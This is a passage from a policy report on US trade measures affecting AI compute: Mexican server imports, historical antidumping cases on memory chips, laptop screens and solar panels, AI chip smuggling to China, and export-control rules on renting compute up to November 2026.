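CCIA attributes the rise in value to servers becoming more expensive. The average unit did become more expensive, but a change in the mix of machines can raise the average just as much without any particular machine's price rising. Suppose an ordinary unit costs $6,000 and an AI server $300,000. If AI servers went from none of the imports to about 5% of them, the average would rise to $21,000, or 3.5 times the old figure. For every 1,000 units imported in 2019, 910 would now be imported, 46 of them AI servers. The starting price is invented, but the arithmetic works for any plausible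 one.

The total computing power of imports can also rise while the number of machines falls. If the price of compute in these machines had fallen as fast as in the leading AI systems, a tripling in import value since 2019 would mean about sixteen times as much computing power. The true figure for Mexico is lower because ordinary machines improved more slowly.

These machines come from Mexico because manufacturers relocated production. Taiwanese contract manufacturers had plants there well before 2018, and moved much of their production for American customers out of China after the United States put tariffs on Chinese computer parts that year. Foxconn, the largest of them, announced in 2024 that it was building a very large plant in Mexico for Nvidia's servers. The plants are real, but most of the value of an AI server lies in accelerators and memory from Taiwan and South Korea, and American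 statistics count the server's full value as imports from Mexico.

The methods used for other goods would give conflicting verdicts on these servers:

- The evasion gap should show nothing unusual, because importers who pay no tariff on a server have no reason to understate its value.
- The Council of Economic Advisers' screen looks only for goods from China, so it would miss accelerators from Taiwan. It could still flag servers if Mexican plants were buying more Chinese processing units.
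- The Commerce Department's shipment matching would pass over a plant that imports boards under the code for computer parts and exports servers under another. It would flag one that imports nearly complete machines and finishes them.
- Exiger treats goods that leave within 90 days as likely to have passed straight through. A $300,000 server loses almost $20,000 of its value in that time at recent rates, so any sensible manufacturer would ship it sooner.
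- Altana's method, which follows goods from factory to factory, could count the full value of nearly every server.

Mexican records of what the plants import, broken down by product code and firm, would be more conclusive than any of these. On present evidence, the rise in value comes mostly from a shift towards AI servers, built in plants that manufacturers moved or expanded for lawful reasons.

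That could change if the United States taxed servers by origin. If the 15% tariff proposed for Taiwan applied to servers and Mexico still paid nothing, an importer would save $45,000 on a $300,000 server by buying it from Mexico instead, where the plants to build it already exist. Whether that counted as relocation or transshipment would depend on how much of the work officials required to be done in Mexico. If they reasoned as Navarro does about the recliner, the importer would still owe the duty on the Taiwanese accelerators inside.

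## Earlier trade disputes over chips, displays and solar panels

The first trade dispute over semiconductors was in 1959, when American transistor makers sought protection from cheap Japanese transistors on national security grounds, according to Flamm's *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (1993). Since then the United States has set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips and put heavy duties on laptop screens and solar panels. All three products were quickly getting cheaper while the measures applied, as AI compute is now, so these disputes are a better guide to compute than disputes over shoes or furniture.

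All three disputes began with or relied on antidumping law, which lets the Commerce Department tax an import that foreign firms sell for less than they charge at home or less than it costs to make. The International Trade Commission (ITC), an independent agency, must first find that the import has harmed an American industry.

### Memory chips from 1986

Japanese firms had won about 70% of the market for one generation of memory chips by 1981, and in 1985 the whole market collapsed. A 256-kilobit chip that cost $31 at the start of 1984 sold for $3 by the middle of 1985. Mostek went bankrupt, and AMD, Intel, Motorola and National Semiconductor stopped making dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of a computer. Texas Instruments and Micron, a small company in Idaho, were the only American firms still making DRAM to sell to other companies.

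In *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, the economist Douglas Irwin doubts that Japanese imports caused the crash. Those imports fell from 29% of American DRAM consumption in 1983 to under 14% in 1985, and Japanese firms lost money too. But the Commerce Department nearly always finds dumping when a company complains, and in March 1986 it announced preliminary rates that averaged 40% on the newer DRAM chips. Rates reached 188% on EPROMs, chips that keep their contents when the power is off. Japan's government settled on 30 July, just before the duties were due to become final.

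Under the agreement, Japanese exporters reported their costs to the Commerce Department, which set a minimum price for each company every quarter. Japan had earlier offered a price floor for sales to the United States alone. American chipmakers refused because Japanese firms would have sold their surplus in other countries, where the Americans also had customers, and left the United States a "high-price island". The final text therefore mentioned third markets, but Japan committed only to monitoring costs and prices there. A secret letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would win slightly over 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years.

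Prices jumped at once because the Commerce Department had based the first price floors on old production data. By late September, the American price of a 256-kilobit chip had almost doubled. It came down when officials corrected the floors, but rose again from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although chip prices normally fall every year. Irwin attributes the second rise mainly to booming demand for computers and to production cuts that Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had urged Japanese firms to make to enforce the agreement.

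EPROM prices help to separate the two causes. EPROMs also had price floors, but their prices did not rise sharply in 1988, because American firms had stayed in that market and Japanese producers controlled too little of the supply to push up the price. DRAM prices stayed well above the floors even after MITI eased off in 1989, which suggests that the Japanese firms had learned to hold back output together. Flamm, whom Irwin cites on this point, also found signs of a cartel.

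American computer makers bore most of the cost. The price floors did not apply inside Japan, so their Japanese rivals could buy the same chips for less. Irwin reports an estimate that American buyers lost $1.2 billion, while foreign chipmakers gained $835 million and American ones $260 million. Foreign chipmakers received about 70 cents of every dollar that buyers lost, whereas a tariff would have brought part of that money to the US Treasury. The same estimate attributes about 2,300 American chip jobs to the agreement, or one for every $520,000 that buyers lost.

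Chips began to get around the price floors within weeks. They were cheaper in Asia than in the United States, and Irwin repeats stories of traders who flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them over the border. A car trunk held about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 per chip was worth $50,000 a trip. Motorola arranged a lawful route in August 1986, before the two governments had signed the agreement. It would buy finished dies from Toshiba, package them in Malaysia and ship them to the United States free of the price floor. Some Japanese firms avoided the floors by opening chip plants in the United States.

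The American government focused on sales in third markets. The Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of Oki Electric, a Japanese chipmaker, into selling DRAM below the floor price in Hong Kong, and American negotiators showed the invoices to their Japanese counterparts. On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese laptops, desktop computers, televisions and power tools. Officials attributed $135 million of the total to sales in third markets and $165 million to slow progress in opening the Japanese market. Except for laptops, they chose goods that Americans could easily buy from other suppliers.

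The tariffs led Japanese firms to begin following MITI's instructions. By November the administration was satisfied about third markets and lifted that part of the tariffs. But cheap sales in those markets ended only because the Japanese government restricted supply at the source, which raised prices for all buyers and gave Japanese firms large profits. Analysts put their 1988 profit on one-megabit DRAM alone at $1.2 billion. Europe, which also paid the higher prices, complained to GATT, the world trade body of the time. A GATT panel ruled in 1988 that Japan's monitoring of prices in third markets broke the rules.

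The price floors lasted five years. Computer makers had complained since 1986 but had no organisation of their own to lobby against the agreement until early 1989, when the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded one. The chipmakers then had to compromise, and a new agreement in June 1991 dropped the floors. It kept the target of a 20% foreign share of Japan's chip market, which foreign firms reached in the last quarter of 1992.

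None of the American firms that had left DRAM came back. Three of them, AMD, Intel and National Semiconductor, joined IBM, Hewlett-Packard and others in 1989 to back a joint venture called U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 because too few buyers would invest or promise to purchase its chips. Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988, but the South Korean firms Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai benefited more. They could sell at the higher world price without being bound by the price floors, and Irwin thinks this sped up their entry. They were already investing in memory, so the agreement probably changed the timing more than the outcome. By the mid-1990s Samsung was the world's largest DRAM producer.

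Micron next filed a complaint against the Korean chipmakers. Samsung's preliminary duty rate was 87%, but the final rate was 0.74% after the company handed over its cost data. In May 1993 a divided U.S. International Trade Commission still found harm to the American industry, according to its report *DRAMs of One Megabit and Above From the Republic of Korea* (1996). American chipmakers later lost interest in such measures. *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (2020) contrasts the "highly interventionist" policy they wanted in the 1980s with their position in the recent dispute with China.

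### Laptop screens from 1991

Reagan's tariff on laptops led Japanese manufacturers to begin assembling them in North America. By 1991 Toshiba was making 15,000 a month in Irvine, California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Shifting Laptops From Southland to Japan*. The United States lifted the tariff that July under the new chip agreement, but weeks later it put a duty on displays, one of the most expensive parts of a laptop.

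The duty covered active-matrix screens, which have a transistor behind each pixel and gave the best colour picture then available. A group of small American display makers had complained of Japanese dumping in 1990. The ITC found in August 1991 that the imports had harmed them, with its acting chairman dissenting, and the Commerce Department set the duty at 62.67%, up from less than 10% in its early findings. Electroluminescent displays, a second type of screen, got a duty of 7.02%.

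The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Certain High-Information Content Flat Panel Displays and Display Glass Therefor From Japan* (1991) defines the taxed goods as displays "whether complete or incomplete, assembled or unassembled". Importers owed the duty even if they shipped a screen in pieces, but not if they shipped it inside a laptop, because the duty did not cover finished computers. A company that assembled laptops in California therefore owed $627 on a $1,000 Japanese screen, while a company that assembled them in Japan owed no duty on the same screen.

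There is little direct evidence of how the duty affected prices. The Los Angeles Times' *End of Tariff May Add Jobs in U.S* (1993) reported that active-matrix screen prices fell during 1992 and that colour laptops became more affordable, with many models under $3,000 by mid-1993. Screen prices were falling everywhere, so they might have fallen faster without the duty. But buyers could choose imported laptops, which were not subject to it, and this limited how much of the duty sellers could pass on.

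Laptop makers moved some production out of the United States. Toshiba said it would ship about 2,000 colour laptops a month from Japan to replace machines made at its plant in Irvine, roughly an eighth of that plant's output. The end of the laptop tariff made this possible and the screen duty made it attractive, so the duty was only partly responsible, though an IBM spokesman called it "an eviction notice from the U.S. government". Apple produced its colour PowerBooks in Ireland and Canada. Hosiden, a Japanese screen maker, had sent 60% of its $29 million of active-matrix exports to the United States in 1990. Tech Monitor reported that it stopped shipping there once its American customers had arranged to build laptops in Europe and Asia. It went on supplying the same customers at their foreign plants.

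One remedy, suggested by Tech Monitor at the time, was to tax the screens inside imported laptops in proportion to their value. The Commerce Department instead withdrew the duty in June 1993. Accounts of the reason differ. Susan Skeath, an economist at Wellesley College who studied the case in 1993, writes that the only remaining American maker of the screens asked for repeal in November 1992 and that the department quickly agreed. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Electroluminescent Flat Panel Displays From Japan* (2000) says the department revoked the duty after a review found no more dumping. Both could be true, since the producer would have had little to lose by asking for repeal if a review had found no dumping.

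Skeath uses a model to explain why a company would ask to lose its protection. In the model, Japanese firms make good screens, an American firm makes poorer ones, and a laptop is only as good as its screen. Buyers differ in how much they will pay for quality. A buyer of type *T* values a laptop of quality *q* at *qT*, so buying it at price *P* gives a benefit of *qT* − *P*. Laptops with the poorer screen sell only if their ratio of price to quality is lower than that of the better laptops.

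Suppose the good screen makes a laptop twice as valuable to every buyer, and Japanese firms sell laptops with that screen for $3,000. Then nobody will buy a laptop with the poorer screen unless it costs less than $1,500. The duty raises the cost of good screens for American laptop makers but not for their Japanese rivals, so the $3,000 laptop stays on sale and the American screen maker gains no new customers among laptop buyers. It may lose some if laptop makers that might have bought its screens move abroad. Press reports at the time said the producer had new ties to laptop makers, which fits this explanation, though the company never gave its reasons publicly.

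After the repeal, Apple said it would move some production of two colour PowerBooks from Ireland and Canada to Colorado, and Toshiba said it might bring some work back to Irvine. Laptop assembly had left the United States and partly returned within two years.

The US screen industry did not revive. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Strategies and Policies for the Domestic Flat Panel Display Industry* (1995), a study for Congress, found no high-volume commercial plant for flat-panel displays in the United States. It found only one company, Optical Imaging Systems, that had made active-matrix screens continuously, and that company supplied small numbers for aircraft cockpits. A competitive plant would have cost at least $400 million, and a new entrant would have faced Japanese rivals with two or three generations of manufacturing experience. Firms could avoid the duty by moving laptop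 assembly abroad, so it gave investors little reason to take that risk. The federal government turned to subsidies and spent about $646 million on display programmes between 1991 and 1995.

The 7% duty on electroluminescent displays lasted much longer, and the ITC voted to keep it in 2000. These screens went mainly into medical, industrial and military equipment. The American firm Planar held more than half the world market for them in 1994, though that market amounted to only 1% of all flat-panel sales. The makers of such equipment probably had less reason than laptop companies to move production abroad because of a 7% duty on one part.

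### Solar panels from 2012

Manufacturers make solar cells from thin slices of silicon called wafers, then assemble the cells into panels. In 2011 SolarWorld, a German company with a factory in Oregon, complained that Chinese firms were dumping cells and panels and receiving subsidies. In late 2012 the Commerce Department imposed antidumping duties of 18% to 250%, plus countervailing duties, which offset foreign government subsidies, of about 15%. After adjustments, most large exporters owed 24% to 36% in total.

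US officials held that a panel comes from the country where its cells were made. Many Chinese firms therefore bought cells in Taiwan and assembled them into panels in China without owing duties. SolarWorld complained again, and from early 2015 the United States taxed panels assembled in China even if the cells came from elsewhere. The new antidumping rates were 27% to 165% and the countervailing rates 28% to 50%. The United States also put duties of 11% to 28% on cells from Taiwan. Chinese companies responded by building cell and panel factories in Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam.

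In January 2018 President Trump imposed a tariff on solar cells and panels from nearly every country, starting at 30% and falling by five percentage points a year. This closed most of the routes through third countries, as the washing machine tariff did that year. But in June 2019 the government exempted panels that collect light on both sides, which were then a small part of the market. Within a few years most imported panels were two-sided. The government ended the exemption in 2024.

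Panel prices fell so far during these years that the effect of the duties is hard to see. World prices dropped from nearly $2 per watt of capacity at the start of 2011 to about 70 cents by the end of 2012, so American buyers paid much less after the first duties than before. The effect is clearer in 2017, when importers were stockpiling ahead of the global tariff and American prices rose from under 40 cents a watt early in the year to nearly 50 cents at the end. By late 2024 panels cost about 10 cents a watt on the world market and 25 to 30 cents in the United States.

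Duties explain much, but not all, of that last difference. The United States also blocks panels linked to forced labour in Xinjiang, China, and offers tax credits that make buyers willing to spend more on American panels.

### Anti-circumvention rules

A company that avoids an antidumping or countervailing duty by finishing a product in another country may be circumventing it, even if the new factory is real and the customs papers are honest. Section 781 of the Tariff Act of 1930 allows the Commerce Department to extend the duty to the finished product. For a product completed in a third country, the department has to establish that:

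- the product is of the same kind as the taxed one;
- the company makes it from parts or materials that come from the taxed country;
- the work in the third country is "minor or insignificant";
- the parts or materials from the taxed country make up a significant share of the product's value;
- extending the duty is appropriate to prevent evasion.

The third condition usually decides the case. Officials look at investment and research in the third country, the nature of the production process, the size of the facilities and the share of the product's value added there. They also consider whether the exporter and the assembler are related, and whether shipments of parts to the third country rose after the original case began.

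The rule differs from the test for country of origin. Under the 2012 decision, a panel with Vietnamese cells is Vietnamese. But if the wafers are Chinese, officials can judge the Vietnamese work minor compared with the rest of the supply chain and charge the duty on Chinese panels. A firm can therefore owe the full amount even if it passes the origin test and commits no fraud.

Auxin Solar, a small panel maker in California, asked for such a ruling on Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam in February 2022. Those countries supplied most American panel imports. Developers began delaying projects as soon as the Commerce Department opened an inquiry, because any duties might apply to panels they had already bought. In June President Biden suspended any resulting duties for two years. American solar installations still fell by about 16% in 2022, though customs seizures under the new forced-labour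 law also held up deliveries.

In August 2023 the Commerce Department ruled that five of the eight companies it examined were circumventing the duties. It extended the duties to all four countries but exempted exporters who certified that their panels used wafers from outside China, or few enough other Chinese parts. Factories could therefore avoid the duties by changing their wafer supplier. Collection began only in June 2024, 28 months after Auxin's request. In August 2025 the Court of International Trade held that Biden's suspension was unlawful.

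American manufacturers had meanwhile asked for new duties directly on imports from the four countries. These duties would apply wherever the wafers came from. The table shows the main stages.

| Date | Goods taxed | Rates | Where supply moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Chinese cells, and panels containing them | 24–36% for most large exporters | Taiwanese cells in panels assembled in China |
| 2015 | Panels assembled in China; Taiwanese cells | China 27–165% plus 28–50%; Taiwan 11–28% | Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam |
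| 2018 | Cells and panels from nearly all countries | 30%, falling over time | Exempt two-sided panels; some assembly in the United States |
| 2023–24 | Southeast Asian panels with Chinese wafers | The Chinese rates | Wafers from outside China |
| 2025 | Panels from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam | For example, 42% for Jinko in Malaysia, 375% for Trina in Thailand, over 3,500% for Cambodia | India, Indonesia, Laos |
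| February 2026 | Panels from India, Indonesia and Laos | Preliminary countervailing duties of about 126%, 104% and 81% | Not yet clear |

The four Southeast Asian countries supplied roughly three-quarters of American solar panel imports in 2024. Imports from India, Indonesia and Laos grew from $289 million in 2022 to about $1.6 billion in 2024, before the 2025 duties took effect, so companies had evidently started moving in anticipation of them.

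The companies that asked for protection fared badly at first. Suniva, a Georgia manufacturer, was already bankrupt when it requested the global tariff, and SolarWorld sold its Oregon factory in 2018. American panel assembly grew quickly only after Congress passed large tax credits for it in 2022, and the country still makes few solar cells. China has more than 80% of the world's capacity at every stage of panel production.

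The duties did not stop solar power from spreading in the United States. Annual installations grew from a little over 3 gigawatts in 2012 to about 50 in 2024, or roughly 25% a year. World installations grew faster, from about 30 gigawatts to about 600, but the duties were not necessarily the reason, because the American market was more developed than many others at the start.

The delay formula used earlier for AI compute gives a rough estimate of how long the duties delay solar power. A large solar farm in the United States costs about $1.10 per watt. If its panels cost 28 cents a watt instead of 10, the whole project costs about 20% more than it would at world prices. With an elasticity of 1 and growth of 25% a year, that increase delays solar power by nine to ten months. The same increase would delay AI compute, which grows 2.5-fold a year, by a little over two months.

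### Which features carry over to accelerators

Server assembly, like laptop assembly, consists largely of fitting together parts that come from elsewhere, and server makers already have plants in several countries. A duty on servers from Taiwan alone would probably shift orders to Mexico, as the duty on screens shifted laptop assembly to Ireland.

The display case also shows why it matters whether a tariff covers chips, servers or both. Most chips reach the United States inside finished devices, and trade statistics do not count them as chips, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025). A tariff on loose accelerators that exempted servers would repeat the mistake of 1991 and drive server assembly out of the country. The chip tariff of January 2026 avoids this by covering servers too. But its technical limits are narrow, so buyers can switch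 to an exempt model if one suits them, as the rule on two-sided solar panels also allowed.

Chip fabrication is much harder to move than solar cell production. Chinese companies could put a solar cell factory in Vietnam or Laos within a year or two, using equipment that many suppliers sell. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Few other companies can make leading-edge logic dies. A duty that applied to Taiwanese dies whatever country they passed through would therefore be harder for buyers to avoid than any solar duty was, at least for several years. Sellers would bear some of the cost, and their margins are far larger than those of solar manufacturers.

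The same concentration makes it less likely that a tariff would create new competitors soon. Korean firms could take advantage of high DRAM prices because memory chips were standard products and the firms had already begun to invest. Accelerators depend on software written for a particular company's chips, so a buyer can't switch suppliers as easily as a computer maker could replace a Toshiba memory chip with a Samsung one. Over a decade that could change, because high prices and uncertain access give large buyers a reason to design their own chips, as Google and Amazon already do, and give China a reason to buy from Huawei.

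High-bandwidth memory is the part of the accelerator supply chain that most resembles the 1986 dispute with Japan over memory chips. Most of it again comes from a few firms in one country, and American officials are again complaining of excess capacity there. If South Korea's government responded to the current American inquiry by holding back new plants, as MITI did in 1987, American buyers would pay more for scarce memory and the extra money would go to the Korean firms, unless Micron, which now also makes this memory, could expand fast enough to fill the gap.

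Smuggling is more profitable with accelerators than it was with memory chips. Eight H200s at $25,000 each would fit in a car trunk, and avoiding a 25% tariff on them would save $50,000, as much as a trader could make from a trunkful of memory chips in 1986. However, an H200 is useful mainly in a server with seven others, and a company that builds large data centres can't buy its chips from people who smuggle them by car. This kind of evasion would more likely supply small buyers.

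Current anti-circumvention rules would do little against rerouted servers because they protect only antidumping and countervailing duties. The chip tariff rests on Section 232 and the proposed country tariffs on Section 301. An antidumping case against accelerators also seems unlikely because Nvidia earns a gross margin of around 75%. Congress or the President could write similar rules into a new tariff, and those rules might well cover a server assembled in Mexico. Eight Taiwanese accelerators at $30,000 each make up $240,000 of a $300,000 server, and assembling it requires little investment compared with making the chips.

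Such rules would still work slowly. Duties were first collected 28 months after Auxin's request, and at recent rates annual sales of AI compute would grow more than eightfold in that time. By the time the loophole closed, most of the chips that had passed through it would be in use, and many would be nearing replacement. Officials could act faster by including servers in the tariff from the start, as they did in January, than by pursuing each new assembly plant.

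Chip buyers are also better organised than they were in 1986. Computer makers took more than two years to form a lobby against the memory price floors, and another two to get them removed. The companies that buy accelerators are among the largest in the world, and they won exemptions before the chip tariff took effect. They would oppose a broad tariff on AI hardware from the start, so any tariff on it is likely to be narrow, temporary or full of exceptions.

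A company can avoid American tariffs on computing hardware by building its data centre in Canada and using it over a network, because no goods pass through American customs. Laptop makers did not have this option. Apple had to ship the laptops it made in Ireland to the United States, where customs officers could have taxed the screens inside if the law had required it.

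## AI chips and rented computing power reaching China through third countries

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia to escape an export control uses the same method as an American company that builds a data centre in Canada to escape a tariff. The chips stay in a country where the operator may lawfully keep them, and only data cross the border. Chinese companies have also obtained American chips physically, through intermediaries who buy them in one country and send them on to China without a licence. This practice, called diversion, resembles the transshipment used to evade tariffs, but the trader hides the goods' destination rather than their origin.

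Until November 2026, American law made diverting chips to China a crime but left renting computing power to Chinese companies mostly a legal grey area. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to China or to any company headquartered there, even if the chips go to that company's office in Singapore. BIS repeated this in a May 2026 memo, according to 段's *Kimi K3太強引來調查！白宮控月之暗面違規使用輝達GB300晶片*. But a Malaysian firm could buy the same chips and rent them to the Singapore office. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

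### Estimates of diverted chips

Researchers have to infer smugglers' sales from press reports and court cases. In *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird (2023) judged that smuggling was happening only on a limited scale and examined how far it could grow. They recommended a chip registry, with random inspections to check that chips were still where their owners claimed. Their study appeared a year after the first export controls, so it is more useful as a description of possible smuggling routes than as an estimate of how many chips were smuggled.

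In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The median is 70% of the number of chips in xAI's Colossus in March 2025. Smuggling at the low end of the range would add little to China's total compute, but at the high end it could equip several of the world's largest data centres.

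The range is wide because the evidence consists largely of journalists' accounts of individual deals, and estimators must judge how many deals went unreported. A count of reported deals can be too low because it misses these, or too high because resellers exaggerate and a consignment that changes hands twice may be reported twice.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates more recently that hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have reached China, according to Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. Stan gives neither a starting date nor a method for the estimate. It is consistent with the 2025 study if it covers every year since 2022, but it would mean that smuggling had grown if it covers only the past year.

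All of these estimates count chips, which is a poor measure of compute. The A100, an Nvidia chip covered by the first export controls in 2022, has a TPP of 4,992, while the B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of 36,000. So 100,000 smuggled A100s provide less compute than 14,000 smuggled B200s.

The delay formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of leakage on this scale. Suppose that export controls, without evasion, would leave Chinese companies with a quarter of the compute they would otherwise have had. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, that would set them back about 18 months. If smuggling and renting doubled their compute, to half of what they would otherwise have had, a delay of nine months would remain.

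### Three court cases

In Texas, a company called Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the US Justice Department, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 5,300 to 6,400 chips.

Prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The indictment describes four shipments. Two delivered a total of 400 A100s, which have about as much total processing performance (TPP) as 126 H200s. Officials stopped the other two, which included ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s.

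Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over transactions worth about $390 million, involving servers that went on to Malaysia. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls as such, so prosecutors accused the men of deceiving the suppliers about who would end up with the servers. If all the money went on AI servers at $300,000 each, with eight accelerators per server, the case involves about 1,300 servers and 10,400 accelerators. The minister responsible said only that the servers might contain Nvidia chips.

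Even on that generous assumption, the three cases come to about 17,000 chips, or an eighth of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 alone. The police may be missing most of the trade, or the estimate may be too high. Prosecutors also take years to bring a case, so chips smuggled in 2026 will mostly appear in indictments from 2027 onwards.

### Moonshot's chips in Thailand and Qingyang

In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which performed close to the best American models on some tests. This led American officials to ask what chips the company had used.

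On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of copying an American model. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips and had accessed GB300 servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. He did not say that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 in Thailand. Ryan Fedasiuk, of the Foundation for American Innovation, has since described the claim in stronger terms, saying in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the White House had stated that Moonshot used the Thai servers to train K3.

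The two hardware claims also differ legally. Acquiring GB300s without a licence would break American export rules, but renting time on someone else's GB300s in Thailand may well have been lawful in July, unless the seller knew the Thai buyer was a front for Moonshot or that the work served a military purpose.

Kratsios published no technical evidence, as Sing Tao Headline's *白宫：月之暗面Kimi K3窃取Anthropic技术、违规获取英伟达AI晶片* (2026) pointed out, and did not say how many chips were involved. Moonshot had not publicly answered the allegations by the next day, according to Hamit's *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (2026). *美點名「月之暗面」竊取技術 指控「蒸餾」Anthropic資料*, from the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網, reports that a Moonshot manager had earlier denied that K3 was a copy of an existing model, and that a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the American claims groundless.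 Neither statement addressed the servers in Thailand.

Moonshot also has an agreement to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba, one of its main investors, to train and run its Kimi models, according to Bloomberg sources cited in Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*. The sources identified the chips as H200s. Alibaba called the H200 claim groundless but didn't deny supplying 20,000 Nvidia chips of some kind. Another person told Bloomberg that Moonshot could get Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, though it was unclear whether by legal renting or unauthorised purchase. Moonshot declined to comment. If these accounts are right, the Thai servers added newer chips to a large existing supply, and nobody outside the company can say how much those servers contributed to K3.

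The evidence is more detailed for a deal inside China. According to financing documents seen by Bloomberg, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The servers' owner is a Beijing company that calls itself a drone distributor. It bought them from a firm that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the documents do not show where that firm got them. Moonshot disputes the documents and told Bloomberg that it has no business relationship with the owner. Nvidia and Super Micro, which made the servers, said they don't deal with the companies involved.

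A bank lent the owner 200 million yuan against the servers and the contract with Moonshot, so it presumably believed that both existed. But a borrower can show a bank a false contract, and Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked about it, which could fit either a real contract or a false one. Nobody has confirmed whether the servers had an American licence. The deal covered only 256 chips, far fewer than the Alibaba cluster, but it is one of the few with a known price.

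Public evidence on rented compute across the whole region is thinner still. Fedasiuk concedes that the amount available to Chinese laboratories in Southeast Asia is hard to assess. He points out that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 although no major AI laboratory has its headquarters there, but that figure reflects where Nvidia sends its invoices. According to Nvidia's annual report for its 2025 financial year, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, while products shipped there accounted for under 2%. Large companies of many nationalities run their purchasing from Singapore, so the gap shows how easily chips can be billed in one country and shipped to another, but it is very weak evidence about how much compute reaches China.

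### The AI Diffusion Rule

In October 2023 BIS tried to stop diversion by extending its licence requirement for advanced chips to dozens of third countries, including most of the Middle East. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world except to a group of close allies. The official aims, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), were to avoid moving the technology offshore and to have the world's AI run "on American rails".

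Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, that could import chips without a licence. For China and other countries under American arms embargoes, the default was to refuse a licence. Most countries were in a middle group, each with a ceiling on the chips it could receive from 2025 to 2027. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) gives the ceiling as 790 million TPP (total processing performance), which the Bureau of Industry and Security could double for governments that promised to protect the chips.

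An American cloud company with the broadest kind of authorisation also had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country of the middle group. These limits mattered as much for remote access as for smuggling, because they would have determined how much compute was available to rent in Malaysia or the Gulf.

Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but days earlier BIS told its officers not to enforce it. The agency argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier, according to Kharon, a firm that sells research on sanctions. Nvidia had made much the same complaint. Since no exporter ever had to obey the ceilings, there is no evidence on whether they would have slowed the spread of compute or merely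 sent buyers to Chinese suppliers.

In May 2025, BIS replaced its AI Diffusion Rule with a policy statement that treated training AI models for Chinese companies as a red flag, a sign of possible military use that a chip supplier has to look into (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). A foreign data centre that trained such a model could end up on the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. The January 2026 licensing rule for H200s also requires the buyer in China to screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Neither measure stopped data centres in third countries from renting ordinary commercial compute to Chinese companies.

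### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule aimed directly at rented computing power, and it took effect three days later. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the operator provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those countries.

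The threshold of 12 million TPP triggers a licence requirement, and officials measure it at one data centre or a group of linked ones, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It is often described as a worldwide limit on what Chinese companies can rent, but a Chinese company could rent just under the threshold from each of ten unconnected data centres in ten countries without any operator needing a licence. The table gives the threshold and the old ceilings in H200s, at 15,832 TPP each.

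| Limit | TPP | H200s |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026: compute for a Chinese company at one data centre or linked group | 12 million | about 758 |
| Diffusion Rule: one buyer's yearly allowance without a licence | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| Diffusion Rule: one middle-group country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| The same, with government commitments | 1.58 billion | about 99,800 |

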